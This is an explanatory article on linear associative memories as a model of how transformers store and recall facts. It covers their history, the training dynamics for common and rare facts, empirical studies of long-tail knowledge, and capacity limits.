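# Linear associative memory as a model of factual recall in transformers

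## Facts as query-answer pairs, and why a matrix can store them

A linear associative memory is a matrix that stores pairs of vectors. Multiplying the matrix by the first vector of a pair gives the second, or something close to it. In research on language models, the first vector represents a query, such as "France, capital of", and the second represents its answer, "Paris". Researchers use this small model to study factual recall, a neural network's ability to correctly complete a prompt such as "The capital of France is" when the prompt does not contain the answer. A large language model stores a great many facts in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and it is hard to tell where a particular fact is stored or why one is missing. For a single matrix, mathematicians can often work out exactly how a fact is stored and why one is missing.

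*Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) represents each fact as a query, made up of a subject and a relation, paired with one correct answer. Its examples range from the capital of France to the boiling point of thulium, which few texts mention.

### From a prompt to a probability

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) sets out the steps from the prompt to these probabilities.

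The model first looks up an embedding for each token, which is a vector of d numbers. It then adds a vector for the token's position, because otherwise "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would start out as the same collection of vectors. A stack of layers follows, and each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions. It assigns a weight to each position up to the current one and computes a weighted sum of what it copies from them. The value-output matrices determine what it copies. The second part, the feed-forward layer or MLP, processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function (for example, replacing negative numbers with zero) and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Both parts add their results to the incoming vector, and researchers call the running total the residual stream.

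After the last layer, the vector at the final position should combine "France" with "capital of". The model scores each token in the vocabulary by taking the dot product of this vector with the token's output vector. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to one. Training compares these probabilities with the token that came next, usually through the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01. Gradient descent repeatedly shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the average loss.

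The linear associative memory keeps the two ends of this process and puts one matrix W in place of everything between them. Each query i has a query embedding e_i and each answer j has an answer embedding u_j, both of dimension d. In the basic model these vectors never change, and training adjusts only W. The score of answer j for query i, and the probability that follows from it, are

$$s_{ji} = u_j^\top W e_i, \qquad p(j \mid i) = \frac{\exp(s_{ji})}{\sum_k \exp(s_{ki})}.$$

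Recall succeeds when the correct answer has the highest score. Its lead over the best wrong answer is the margin.

### Two facts in one matrix

An example with two facts in two dimensions shows how the storage works. Let the query "France, capital of" have the embedding e₁ = (0.8, 0.6) and "Japan, capital of" have e₂ = (0.6, −0.8). Let the answer "Paris" have the embedding u₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and "Tokyo" have u₂ = (0.8, −0.6). All four vectors have length one. The two query vectors are orthogonal (their dot product is zero), and so are the two answer vectors.

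The outer product of an answer with a query is the table of all products of one component of the answer with one component of the query. Storing the facts means adding the two tables:

$$W = u_1 e_1^\top + u_2 e_2^\top = \begin{pmatrix}0.48 & 0.36\\ 0.64 & 0.48\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0.48 & -0.64\\ -0.36 & 0.48\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.96 & -0.28\\ 0.28 & 0.96\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying W by e₁, the query for the capital of France, gives (0.6, 0.8), the vector for Paris. The result is exact because W e₁ equals u₁ times the dot product of e₁ with itself, which is one, plus u₂ times the dot product of e₂ with e₁, which is zero. Paris therefore scores 1 and Tokyo scores 0, and the softmax gives Paris a probability of 73 per cent. Multiplying W by five would raise that to over 99 per cent without changing which answer scores highest. Both facts contribute to each of the four numbers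 in W, so no single entry stores the capital of France.

A third fact spoils this. In two dimensions no further query can be orthogonal to both of the first two. Suppose that "Italy, capital of" has the embedding e₃ = (1, 0) and "Rome" has u₃ = (0, 1), and add their outer product to W as before. The scores become:

| Query | Paris | Tokyo | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, capital of | 1.64 | −0.48 | 1.60 |
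| Japan, capital of | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Italy, capital of | 1.60 | 0.00 | 1.28 |

The matrix now gives Paris as the capital of Italy, and the margin for France has dropped from 1 to 0.04. This effect, called interference, occurs because the embeddings overlap, so each stored pair changes the scores of the others. Part of the problem comes from building the matrix by adding outer products. The matrix with rows (0.1, 0.7) and (0.5, 1.0) recalls all three capitals correctly, with margins of 0.10, 0.40 and 0.04. Training can search for such matrices, which is one reason to train W instead of writing it down. Storing more items than there are dimensions by giving them overlapping vectors is called superposition.

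Overlap is a milder problem in real models, which have far more than two dimensions. Bietti and colleagues point out that random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal, with dot products of about 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. For d = 1,024, this is roughly 0.03, compared with 0.8 for the France and Italy vectors in the example.

### Origins around 1970

The idea comes from attempts to explain biological memory. In the 1960s some scientists compared the brain to a hologram, a photographic plate that spreads each stored image over its whole surface, so that local damage does not erase any one image. Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins argued in *Non-Holographic Associative Memory* (1969) that other devices could model memory better than the hologram. Willshaw analysed one such device at length in *Models of Distributed Associative Memory* (1971). It is a grid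 of input lines and output lines with a switch at every crossing. Storing a pair of patterns turns on the switches where an active input line meets an active output line. During recall, an output line fires if enough pulses reach it through the switches. Willshaw calculated that a large grid can hold up to 0.69 bits of information per switch. This memory is not linear, because a switch that is on has the same effect however many stored pairs use it.

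Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, removed that limit by making each matrix entry a sum of products of signals, which gives the sum of outer products in the example above. He showed that recall is perfect if the query vectors (his "keys") are orthogonal and equally long, and that otherwise "crosstalk" from the other stored pairs distorts the result. Anderson (1972), in *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory*, reached the same structure from physiology. In his model, the connection between two nerve cells changes in proportion to the product of their activities, and presenting one pattern of a pair produces the other plus a calculable amount of noise. Setting W to the sum of the outer products of answers with queries is now called the Hebbian rule, after the psychologist Donald Hebb.

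Readers who already know about associative memory probably know it from Hopfield networks, which have a harder task. In *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982), Hopfield stored patterns in a network of on-off units that all connect to one another. The network starts from a damaged or partial pattern, and its units switch one at a time until nothing changes. Recall succeeds if every unit in the final state matches the stored pattern. In Hopfield's simulations with 100 units, the network nearly always kept 5 stored patterns intact. With 15, only about half of the patterns survived with fewer than five errors, and the rest ended in quite different states.

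A linear associative memory with a fixed list of answers only has to score the right answer above its competitors, so W e_i need not equal the answer vector. In *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026) make this the defining difference between selecting an answer and reproducing it. The second three-capital matrix shows how far the output can be from the right answer's vector. For Japan it outputs (−0.5, −0.5), far from Tokyo's (0.8, −0.6), yet Tokyo still wins with a score of −0.1 because Rome and Paris score lower. Kohonen had already proposed reading the output this way, classifying patterns by giving each class one output element and choosing the largest.

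The fixed list also weakens an objection Hopfield raised against linear memories. He noted that a blend of 60 per cent of one stored input and 40 per cent of another produces a blend of the two outputs, which is generally meaningless. In the two-fact matrix, such a blend of the France and Japan queries gives Paris a score of 0.6 and Tokyo 0.4, so choosing the highest score still selects Paris.

### Why the idea returned for transformers

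Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's weights, but for some years researchers studied them much less than the attention layers. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) interpreted each row of a layer's first matrix as a key and each row of its second matrix as a value. The dot product of a key with the incoming vector measures how well they match, and the layer adds the corresponding value to its output in proportion to that match. Without the nonlinear function between them, the two matrices would multiply into a single one, and the layer would be a linear associative memory.

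They tested this on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 keys in each layer. For 160 randomly chosen keys, they collected the 25 text fragments that activated each key most strongly. Graduate students looked for repeated patterns in these fragments and found at least one for every key. In the lower layers the patterns were mostly superficial, such as fragments ending in the same word, while keys in the upper layers tended to respond to topics such as television shows. The values were harder to interpret. The researchers converted each value into a ranking of the vocabulary and checked whether the top word was the one that followed the key's strongest fragment. In the first ten layers it almost never was. In the upper layers the rate rose to 3.5 per cent, compared with 0.0004 per cent expected by chance.

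The same experiments are also evidence against the idea that each key-value pair literally holds one fact. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 per cent of the pairs in a layer, and in at least 68 per cent of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every pair in it, so the layer's output was usually a blend. Also, one of the patterns that the students identified, "ends with the word 'press'", is not a fact about the world.

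Bietti and colleagues connected the theory more closely to the old matrix memories. They generated sequences of characters with the letter-pair statistics of Shakespeare, but chose new followers for a few trigger characters in each sequence. Predicting well therefore required both general knowledge stored in the model's weights and information from the current sequence. Two-layer transformers predicted these followers with over 99 per cent accuracy when the triggers stayed the same across sequences and 95 per cent when they varied. One-layer models reached about 55 per cent.

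The researchers then simplified the two-layer model, fixing its embeddings at random values, and wrote down which outer products each trained matrix should contain. They tested these predictions by counting how often a matrix gave the correct partner the highest score. The matrices did learn the expected pairs, and the model learned general letter-pair statistics, which the feed-forward matrix can store, before it learned to use the context. Late in training the matrices fit the predictions slightly less well, apparently because the feed-forward and attention matrices had begun to share the work. The researchers also proved that when a linear associative memory is trained with fixed embeddings and cross-entropy loss, gradient descent always produces a weighted sum of outer products of answers with queries, plus a remnant of the starting matrix. Ordinary training thus produces the sum that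 Kohonen and Anderson had postulated, with weights that the data determine.

Later work still uses this idea. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, treat both attention and feed-forward layers as associative memories and measure their recall with a signal-to-noise ratio. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares feed-forward memories with features extracted by a separate network trained for that purpose. The idea also underlies both methods for editing facts in trained models and proofs about one-layer transformers that store facts.

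The evidence suggests that a trained model stores facts in more than one place. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, traced how GPT-2 small, an early 12-layer model from OpenAI, completes sentences about capital cities. Two attention heads (separate attention units in a layer) in the later layers copied the country's name to the final position, and a feed-forward layer then pushed the residual stream towards the name of the capital. But one of those heads also did part of the lookup. When the researchers applied its value-output matrices directly to the embedding of a country, some correct capitals appeared among the five highest-scoring tokens. Together, those matrices form a single linear map from country to capital, so this head matches the linear associative memory more closely than a feed-forward layer does.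 The researchers found the same general mechanism in other models up to Llama-2 with 7 billion weights. All of these models are small and old by the standards of 2026, so the result is weaker evidence about how attention heads and feed-forward layers share the work in current systems.

### What the simplification removes

The basic model takes its query as a single finished vector, so it leaves out word order and attention. A transformer does much of its work before it has such a vector, because it has to find "France" and "capital" among the other words of a sentence and combine them. In the basic model, the researcher decides in advance whether "The capital of France is" and "France has its capital in" count as the same query.

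The linear memory also leaves out depth. It performs one multiplication, whereas in the 16-layer model that Geva and colleagues studied, only about a third of the final predictions were in place after the bottom few layers, and later layers adjusted the rest.

Without a nonlinearity, a matrix cannot store some sets of facts if each query is only a sum of parts. The flag of Poland is white at the top and red at the bottom, and the flag of Indonesia is the reverse. Suppose that each query is the vector for a country plus the vector for a stripe. The score for white minus the score for red is then a number for the country plus a number for the stripe. The differences for "Poland, top" and "Indonesia, bottom" therefore have the same total as those for "Poland, bottom" and "Indonesia, top". But the first total must be positive and the second negative, so no matrix W can store all four facts. Bietti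 and colleagues point out more generally that a linear memory maps a sum of inputs to the sum of their outputs, so it cannot give the combination an output of its own. The basic model avoids the problem by giving each pair of subject and relation its own vector, which assumes that an earlier, nonlinear step has built it.

Finally, the embeddings stay fixed. This makes the mathematics manageable because the cross-entropy loss is then a convex function of W, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. In a real transformer the embeddings change during training, so the overlap of 0.8 between the queries for France and Italy could change too.

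## Training the memory on common and rare facts

The Hebbian rule gives every stored pair the same weight, but training gives them different weights because ordinary text repeats some facts thousands of times more often than others. We can calculate the size of this difference for the linear associative memory and compare it with the facts that real language models get right and wrong.

### The formal model

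Li and colleagues start from N query-answer pairs. Pair i has a frequency p_i, which is its share of the training examples. All embeddings have length one. The query embeddings are orthogonal to one another, and so are the answer embeddings. This requires at least as many dimensions as pairs, and they set the embedding dimension d equal to N. A memory with 1,024 dimensions then has about a million weights but holds only 1,024 facts, far fewer than it could hold with overlapping embeddings.

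The matrix W starts at zero. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, averaged over the training examples:

$$L(W)=\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i\,L_i(W),\qquad L_i(W)=-\ln p(i\mid i),$$

where p(i | i) is the probability that the memory gives to the correct answer for query i.

Li and colleagues also sort the pairs into G groups of C equally common pairs each, so that N = GC. If a group makes up 20 per cent of the training examples and contains 50 pairs, each of its pairs has a frequency of 0.4 per cent. Pairs are grouped by frequency, not meaning, so the capital of France and the chemical formula of water could belong to the same group, while the capitals of France and Tuvalu would not. Nothing in W or in the embeddings marks which group a pair is in. The researchers need the groups mainly to analyse Muon, an optimizer that changes how much each pair influences training. Their results for gradient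 descent hold for any list of frequencies.

### The gradient

Gradient descent needs to know how the loss changes when W changes. For a single query i, the derivative of the loss with respect to the score of answer j is p(j | i) − y_ji, where y_ji is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for every other. This is the prediction error. The score itself is u_j multiplied by W and e_i, so its derivative with respect to W is the outer product of u_j with e_i. Multiplying the two derivatives, weighting by frequency and adding up gives

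$$\nabla L(W)=\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\; p_i\,\bigl(p(j\mid i)-y_{ji}\bigr)\;u_j e_i^\top .$$

Each term in the gradient is the product of a frequency, a prediction error and an outer product. Each step of gradient descent subtracts the gradient, multiplied by a step size η, from W. For the query "France, capital of", the error is negative for the correct answer, "Paris", so the step adds a multiple of their outer product to W. The error is positive for wrong answers, so the step subtracts a multiple of each one's outer product with the query.

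With 100 pairs and W at zero, every answer starts with a probability of 1 per cent. The error is −0.99 for the correct answer and 0.01 for each of the others. The first step therefore produces almost exactly the Hebbian matrix, but with each outer product weighted by the frequency of its pair. In later steps the errors shrink at different speeds, so these weights drift away from the frequencies.

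Orthogonality makes the rest of the calculation easy. To find how a step changes the score of answer k for query l, multiply the change in W by u_k on the left and by e_l on the right. A term for answer j and query i then picks up the factor (u_k · u_j)(e_i · e_l), which is zero unless j = k and i = l. The score changes by

$$-\eta\,p_l\,\bigl(p(k\mid l)-y_{kl}\bigr),$$

which involves no other query. Training on the capital of France leaves every score for the capital of Japan as it was, and the problem splits into N separate problems that differ only in their frequencies.

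### How fast one fact is learned

For any one query, the wrong answers all start with the same score and all receive the same changes, so their scores stay equal. A single number then describes progress on pair i, namely the gap Δ_i between the correct score and the wrong ones, which is also its margin. From the score changes above, each step increases it as follows:

$$\Delta_i(t+1)=\Delta_i(t)+\eta\,p_i\,\frac{N}{e^{\Delta_i(t)}+N-1}.$$

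At the start the fraction equals one, and the gap grows by η p_i per step. As the correct answer becomes more probable, the exponential in the denominator takes over and growth slows down, because a small error produces a small gradient. If the steps are small enough to treat time as continuous, the recursion integrates to

$$e^{\Delta_i}-1+(N-1)\Delta_i=\eta\,N\,p_i\,t .$$

Frequency and time appear here only as a product, so a pair that is ten times rarer goes through the same stages but takes ten times as long over each.

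Late in training the exponential outweighs the other terms on the left, so that e to the power Δ_i is about η N p_i t. The loss of pair i is ln(1 + (N − 1)e^(−Δ_i)), which is then roughly 1/(η p_i t). Li and colleagues use a step size of one, which gives the law

$$L_i(t)\approx\frac{1}{p_i\,t},\qquad L(t)=\sum_i p_i L_i(t)\approx\frac{N}{t}.$$

Every pair eventually contributes about 1/t to the average loss, whatever its frequency, because a rare pair has a large loss but a small weight. The average is therefore a poor measure of how well the memory has learned the rare facts.

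Take 100 pairs in two groups of 50. The common group makes up 90 per cent of the training examples and the rare group 10 per cent, so each common pair has a frequency of 0.018 and each rare pair 0.002. With a step size of one, the recursion gives these values:

| Step | Common pair: probability of correct answer | Common pair: loss | Rare pair: probability of correct answer | Rare pair: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
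| 0 | 1.0% | 4.61 | 1.0% | 4.61 |
| 100 | 5.6% | 2.88 | 1.2% | 4.41 |
| 1,000 | 91.8% | 0.086 | 6.7% | 2.71 |
| 10,000 | 99.4% | 0.0058 | 92.9% | 0.074 |

After 1,000 steps the average loss has fallen from 4.61 to about 0.35, but half of the facts still have a probability below 7 per cent. The common pairs reach a loss of 0.05 after about 1,490 steps, while the rare pairs take about 13,400, nine times as many.

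At step 10,000, the simple law gives 0.0056 for the common pairs, which is close to the exact value, but 0.05 for the rare pairs, where the exact value is 0.074. The law omits the term (N − 1)Δ_i, which for the rare pairs is still more than half as large as the exponential. The law becomes accurate only once a fact is well learned, which happens later for rare facts.

This analysis is hard to apply to wrong answers because, with orthogonal embeddings, the gap of every pair is positive after the first step, however rare the pair is. At step 1,000, the correct answer to a rare query has a probability of only 6.7 per cent, but each of the 99 wrong answers has less than 1 per cent. Frequency affects the correct answer's probability but not its rank, so choosing the highest-scoring answer gets all 100 facts right from the first step onwards. Errors appear if one samples answers according to their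 probabilities, or if the embeddings overlap, because interference from common pairs can then exceed the small gap of a rare pair.

### When the training answers are sometimes wrong

Without errors in the data, no finite W minimizes the loss. The loss approaches zero as the gaps grow without limit, and each doubling of training time only halves it. Li and colleagues consider a second version of the model more realistic. In this version, a training example shows the correct answer with probability 1 − ε, and with probability ε it shows one drawn at random from all N answers, including the correct one. The correct answer therefore follows its query in a fraction 1 − ε + ε/N of examples, and each wrong answer in a fraction ε/N.

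The loss is now lowest when the predicted probabilities match these shares. That happens at a finite gap,

$$\Delta^{*}=\ln\frac{N\,(1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon/N)}{\varepsilon}.$$

For 100 pairs and 10 per cent noise, the best gap is 6.8, which gives the correct answer a probability of 90.1 per cent. The loss at this gap is 0.78. Training can remove the excess loss above this value but cannot go below it, because nobody can predict which wrong answer will turn up.

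Label noise adds one term to the recursion. Each step now changes the gap by

$$\eta\,p_i\left(\frac{N}{e^{\Delta_i}+N-1}-\varepsilon\right),$$

so the occasional wrong answers pull the gap down whenever it grows beyond Δ*. Close to Δ*, each step removes a fixed fraction of the remaining distance, equal to η p_i ε(1 − ε + ε/N). The excess loss is proportional to the square of that distance and therefore falls exponentially. In the example with two groups, a step size of one and 10 per cent noise, the excess loss of a common pair eventually halves about every 210 steps and that of a rare pair about every 1,900.

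Li and colleagues prove a general limit on this speed. Late in training, the excess loss of pair i is at least a constant times

$$(\ln N)^2\,e^{-\eta\,p_i\,t}.$$

The true decline can be much slower than the limit allows. With 10 per cent noise, the rate in the exponent is about 0.18 η p_i.

The most common pair limits how much a larger step size can help the rare pairs, because the whole matrix shares one step size. If η times the most common pair's frequency exceeds a certain constant, that pair's gap overshoots Δ* by more at each step and never settles. A pair that is a thousand times rarer therefore has to learn a thousand times more slowly. In a simulation with 100 pairs in ten groups, 10 per cent noise and 50 training steps, Li and colleagues had to multiply the step size of gradient descent by 25 before the difference between common and rare pairs became visible.

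The noise model is crude because it treats all wrong answers as equally likely. Texts that get the capital of Australia wrong usually name Sydney and hardly ever Oslo. A memory trained on real mistakes would have to suppress one strong competitor instead of many weak ones.

### From single facts to a scaling law

Each pair's excess loss falls exponentially, but the total does not when the frequencies are spread over a wide range. Suppose that the share of group g in the training data is proportional to g to the power −β, with β greater than one. Such power laws describe word frequencies in many languages, a regularity known as Zipf's law. Set the step size as large as stability allows, so that η times the frequency of a pair in group g is g to the power −β. The limit on learning speed then gives

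$$L(T)-L^{*}\;\gtrsim\;\ln N\;\frac{\sum_{g} g^{-\beta}\,e^{-g^{-\beta}T}}{\sum_g g^{-\beta}}$$

after T steps, where L* is the floor and the symbol ≳ means "at least a constant times".

The exponential in the sum works almost like a switch. It is close to zero for groups with g to the power β well below T, which training can have learned by then, and close to one for groups well above T, which it has barely touched. The boundary lies near g = T^(1/β). What remains is the share of the data that belongs to groups beyond the boundary, and integrating g to the power −β from there on gives the scaling law for gradient descent:

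$$L(T)-L^{*}\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\ln N}{T^{\,1-1/\beta}} .$$

The proof assumes that the number of groups grows with the training time, so that training stops roughly when the memory begins to learn the rarest group.

With β = 2, the boundary moves out as the square root of the number of steps. After 100 steps it lies near group 10, and if the list of groups is very long, the groups beyond it hold about 6 per cent of the data. After 10,000 steps the boundary is near group 100, and about 0.6 per cent of the data lies beyond it. Training for a hundred times as many steps reduces the unlearned part to a tenth, as the exponent of one half implies. Each fact still improves exponentially once the boundary reaches its group, but the total falls slowly because rarer groups remain unlearned.

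The loss falls much more slowly when the exponent is smaller. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) ranked 65,026 concepts in OpenAlex, a database of scholarly works, by frequency and measured an exponent of 1.23. If facts followed the same curve, the excess loss under gradient descent could fall no faster than about T to the power −0.19, and reducing it to a tenth would take more than 200,000 times as many steps. The exponent also varied by subject, from about 1 for broad fields to between 3 and 4 for niche topics, so no single value of β fits every subject.

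At β = 1 or below, the argument of Li and colleagues no longer applies, because the rare groups together hold a share of the data that does not shrink to zero. In *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, Kunstner and Bach (2025) analysed this case for a similar one-matrix model that predicts each word from the previous one. They found that the number of steps must grow with the size of the vocabulary, because more items are needed to cover the same share of the data. With β = 1 and a million items, for example, the most common 90 per cent of the data covers roughly 240,000 items, and that number rises as the list gets longer.

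### What trained language models show

The model's central prediction is that the frequency of a query-answer pair determines how well training has stored it at a given time. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) provided the classic evidence in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. For each quiz question, they used software that recognises people, places and other entities to count the documents in several public training corpora that mention both its subject and its answer. For the question of where Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both "Dante" and "Florence". The accuracy of BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion weights, rose from 25 per cent on questions with about ten relevant documents to over 55 per cent on questions with about ten thousand.

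The number of documents that mention the subject, or the number that mention the answer, also seemed to predict accuracy. But neither count was related to accuracy among questions whose subject and answer occurred together in fewer than five documents. This agrees with the gradient formula, in which the frequency is that of the subject-answer pair.

Kandpal and colleagues found that people who could consult the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that the correlation does not arise because questions about obscure things are harder. They then trained a model with 4.8 billion weights twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions, which removed about 30 per cent of the corpus. Accuracy dropped sharply on the sampled questions that had originally had many relevant documents. It hardly dropped on those that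 had had few, which the first model could not answer well either. This is good evidence that repetition causes recall, but the size of the effect is less certain because the second model also trained for 30 per cent fewer steps.

The linear memory correctly predicts that recall improves as facts become more common, but it greatly overstates how steeply. In the example with 100 pairs, a fact whose correct answer has a probability of 25 per cent would reach 99.97 per cent if it were a thousand times more common. BLOOM's accuracy only slightly more than doubled over the same range. Part of the difference comes from the counts. When Kandpal and colleagues read 300 of the matched documents, only a third contained enough information to answer the question, so two questions with the same count could differ a lot in how often the text stated the answer. Averaging over many such questions flattens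 a steep curve. The linear memory also has enough dimensions to give each fact its own, whereas a model with too little capacity could fail on facts it has seen many times.

A pair's frequency is harder to define when a person or place has several names. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) counted both how often an entity occurs under any name and how often it occurs under the name used in the question. In Pythia-12B, an open model with public training data, both counts predicted accuracy. The count for the entity as a whole was the better predictor, and the difference was statistically significant for questions that used the main name. Real models evidently carry over some of what they learn from one name to another. A linear associative memory could not do this if every name were a separate query with its own orthogonal embedding, because only the frequency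 of the name in the question could then matter.

*LMEnt* (2025) tracked which facts a model learned and forgot during training and found that frequency alone did not determine which ones. When a fact first appears in training and how the text mentions it may also matter. A model with one billion weights was more accurate when the training text named both entities explicitly. In the noiseless linear memory with orthogonal embeddings, forgetting is impossible because no training step reduces the gap of any pair.

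### Larger models and rarer facts

Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of weights. Extrapolating from this trend, they estimated that a BLOOM model would need over 10^18 weights to match people on these questions, more than five million times as many as the largest BLOOM had.

Newer results suggest a much lower price, though they come from different tasks. Smith and colleagues asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, which ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million works in OpenAlex, to the prevention of school dropout in rural areas, with 32. An automated service compared the references with real publications, and Kimi K2, another language model, judged their relevance. For 16 models of known size, the resulting quality score between 0 and 1 followed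 an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{quality}=\sigma\bigl(1.48\,\log_{10}P+0.46\,\log_{10}S-5.19\bigr),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where P is the number of weights in billions and S is the number of works on the topic. By this formula, doubling the number of weights makes up for a topic that is ten times rarer. To bring the rarest topic up to a score of 0.90, a model would need tens of trillions of weights. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion, scored 0.43 on that topic and 0.90 on climate change.

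The formula explains about 60 per cent of the variation between models and topics. Model size accounts for 42 percentage points of this and topic frequency for the other 18. As in BLOOM, frequency has a mild effect. A tenfold increase in the number of works raises a score of 0.50 to only 0.61, whereas in the 100-pair example a tenfold increase in frequency raises a probability from 50 to 98 per cent. But the number of works on a topic is a loose stand-in for p_i, because more papers on climate change, for example, repeat some old facts but also add new ones. The study is also observational, as the researchers had no access to the models' training data.

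The same study also measured citation counts, which come closer to the frequency of a single fact because a paper that others cite often should appear often in the training text. The genuine papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the version with 405 billion weights. The larger model thus recalled less-cited papers, much as longer training moves the boundary between learned and unlearned groups in the linear memory. Smith and colleagues attribute the effect of size to interference, which is weaker in a model with more capacity. The orthogonal memory has no interference, so it cannot reproduce this effect.

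The mistakes also differ. In the noiseless linear memory, all wrong answers to a query remain equally probable, whereas small language models that did not know a reference gave common ones instead. Eight of the nine political science references that Llama 3.2 1B gave were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B used the surname Smith in all 24 topics. In the formal model, every answer belongs to exactly one query, so no answer can become common across many queries.

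Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) challenge the simple picture in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, which examines whether models fail on rare facts because they never stored them. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A model counted as having encoded a fact if, given the passage leading up to the answer, it could either supply the answer or respond correctly to a direct question placed at the end of the passage. It counted as recalling the fact if it could also answer four separate questions without the passage. Two of the four gave the answer and asked for the subject. Models attempted each question eight times and passed if more than half of their gradable answers were correct.

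For Gemini 3 Pro, one of the strongest models at the start of 2026, the results for the most and least popular fifths of the Wikipedia pages were:

| | Popular pages | Rare pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Encoded facts recalled directly | 84.6% | 63.3% |

The model had encoded nearly all of the rare facts, but it failed to recall over a third of them when the questions were asked on their own. The older explanation, that the facts were never encoded, still holds for small models. Gemma 3 with one billion weights failed to encode 85 per cent of the facts, compared with 23 per cent for the version with 27 billion.

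The test is limited because page views are only a proxy for training frequency. Developers probably favour Wikipedia when they assemble training data, so even its least popular pages may be more familiar to a model than most obscure facts. The high rate of encoding is therefore weak evidence about facts that appear once on a forgotten website. *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) provides separate supporting evidence. It gave a model documents from the model's own training data alongside the questions, which greatly reduced the model's difficulties with rare facts. The model could use the information when the documents were provided, even though training on them had not made it reliably available.

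The linear memory has no direct counterpart to a fact that is stored but cannot be recalled. One could treat the Wikipedia passage and the bare question as two queries with the same answer. Training then raises the margin for the passage, which occurs in the text, but not for the question, which may never have occurred. This would explain failures on bare questions in general, but it would explain why they are more frequent for rare facts only if popular facts also appear in more varied wordings. Calderon and colleagues also found that the gap between popular and rare facts shrank from about 21 to 12.5 percentage points when Gemini 3 Pro could reason before answering, whereas the linear memory answers with a single matrix multiplication and cannot improve by taking longer.

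## How many facts one matrix can hold

The analysis of training assumed orthogonal embeddings, which limit the memory to d pairs. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) proved that with random embeddings, which overlap slightly, the number of pairs one matrix can recall grows almost in proportion to d², the number of weights. In 2026, two research groups found a formula that gives a limit of about 46,500 pairs for d = 1,000.

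### Interference as noise

Suppose that the components of all embeddings are independent normal random numbers with variance 1/d, which makes every vector about one unit long. Suppose also that each query has an answer of its own. Under the Hebbian rule, the score of answer j for query i is

$$s_{ji}=\sum_{k=1}^{N}(u_j\cdot u_k)\,(e_k\cdot e_i).$$

For the correct answer, the term k = i contributes about 1. Nearly all other terms are products of two small dot products, each around 1/√d, so they are around 1/d and equally likely to be positive or negative. Because they partly cancel, the sum of N of them, which is the interference in each score, has a standard deviation of about √N/d. With 13,200 pairs in 1,000 dimensions, this is 0.115, which is small compared with the correct answer's score of about 1.

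But each query has N − 1 wrong answers, and a single high score among them is enough to spoil recall. A normal random number exceeds z standard deviations with a probability of roughly e^(−z²/2). The highest of N such numbers therefore lies near the point where N times this probability equals one, which is z = √(2 ln N). For 13,200 pairs, that is 4.4 standard deviations. The correct score must beat

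$$\frac{\sqrt N}{d}\,\sqrt{2\ln N}.$$

The strongest competitor's score typically reaches 1, the average correct score, when N ln N / d² equals 1/2. This ratio is called the load of the memory. It contains a logarithm because the correct answer has to beat the strongest of N competitors, which is much harder than beating a typical one.

The correct scores also suffer from interference. Among N queries, the unluckiest one has a correct score that lies √(2 ln N) standard deviations below 1. For a Hebbian memory with 1,000 dimensions, these estimates give the following values:

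| Pairs | Standard deviation of interference | Highest wrong score for a typical query | Lowest correct score among all queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 13,200 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 30,000 | 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| 46,500 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The Hebbian rule begins to make mistakes at 13,200 pairs, when the lowest correct score falls to the level of the highest wrong score. At 30,000 pairs it still answers most queries correctly, so a better matrix would only have to correct a minority.

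### The exact limit

Barnfield and colleagues proved that, as d grows, some matrix almost certainly recalls all N pairs if the load stays below 1/2, and almost certainly no matrix does if it stays above 1/2. They also proved that the Hebbian rule recalls all the pairs only up to a load of 1/8. In 1,000 dimensions, the two limits correspond to about 46,500 and 13,200 pairs.

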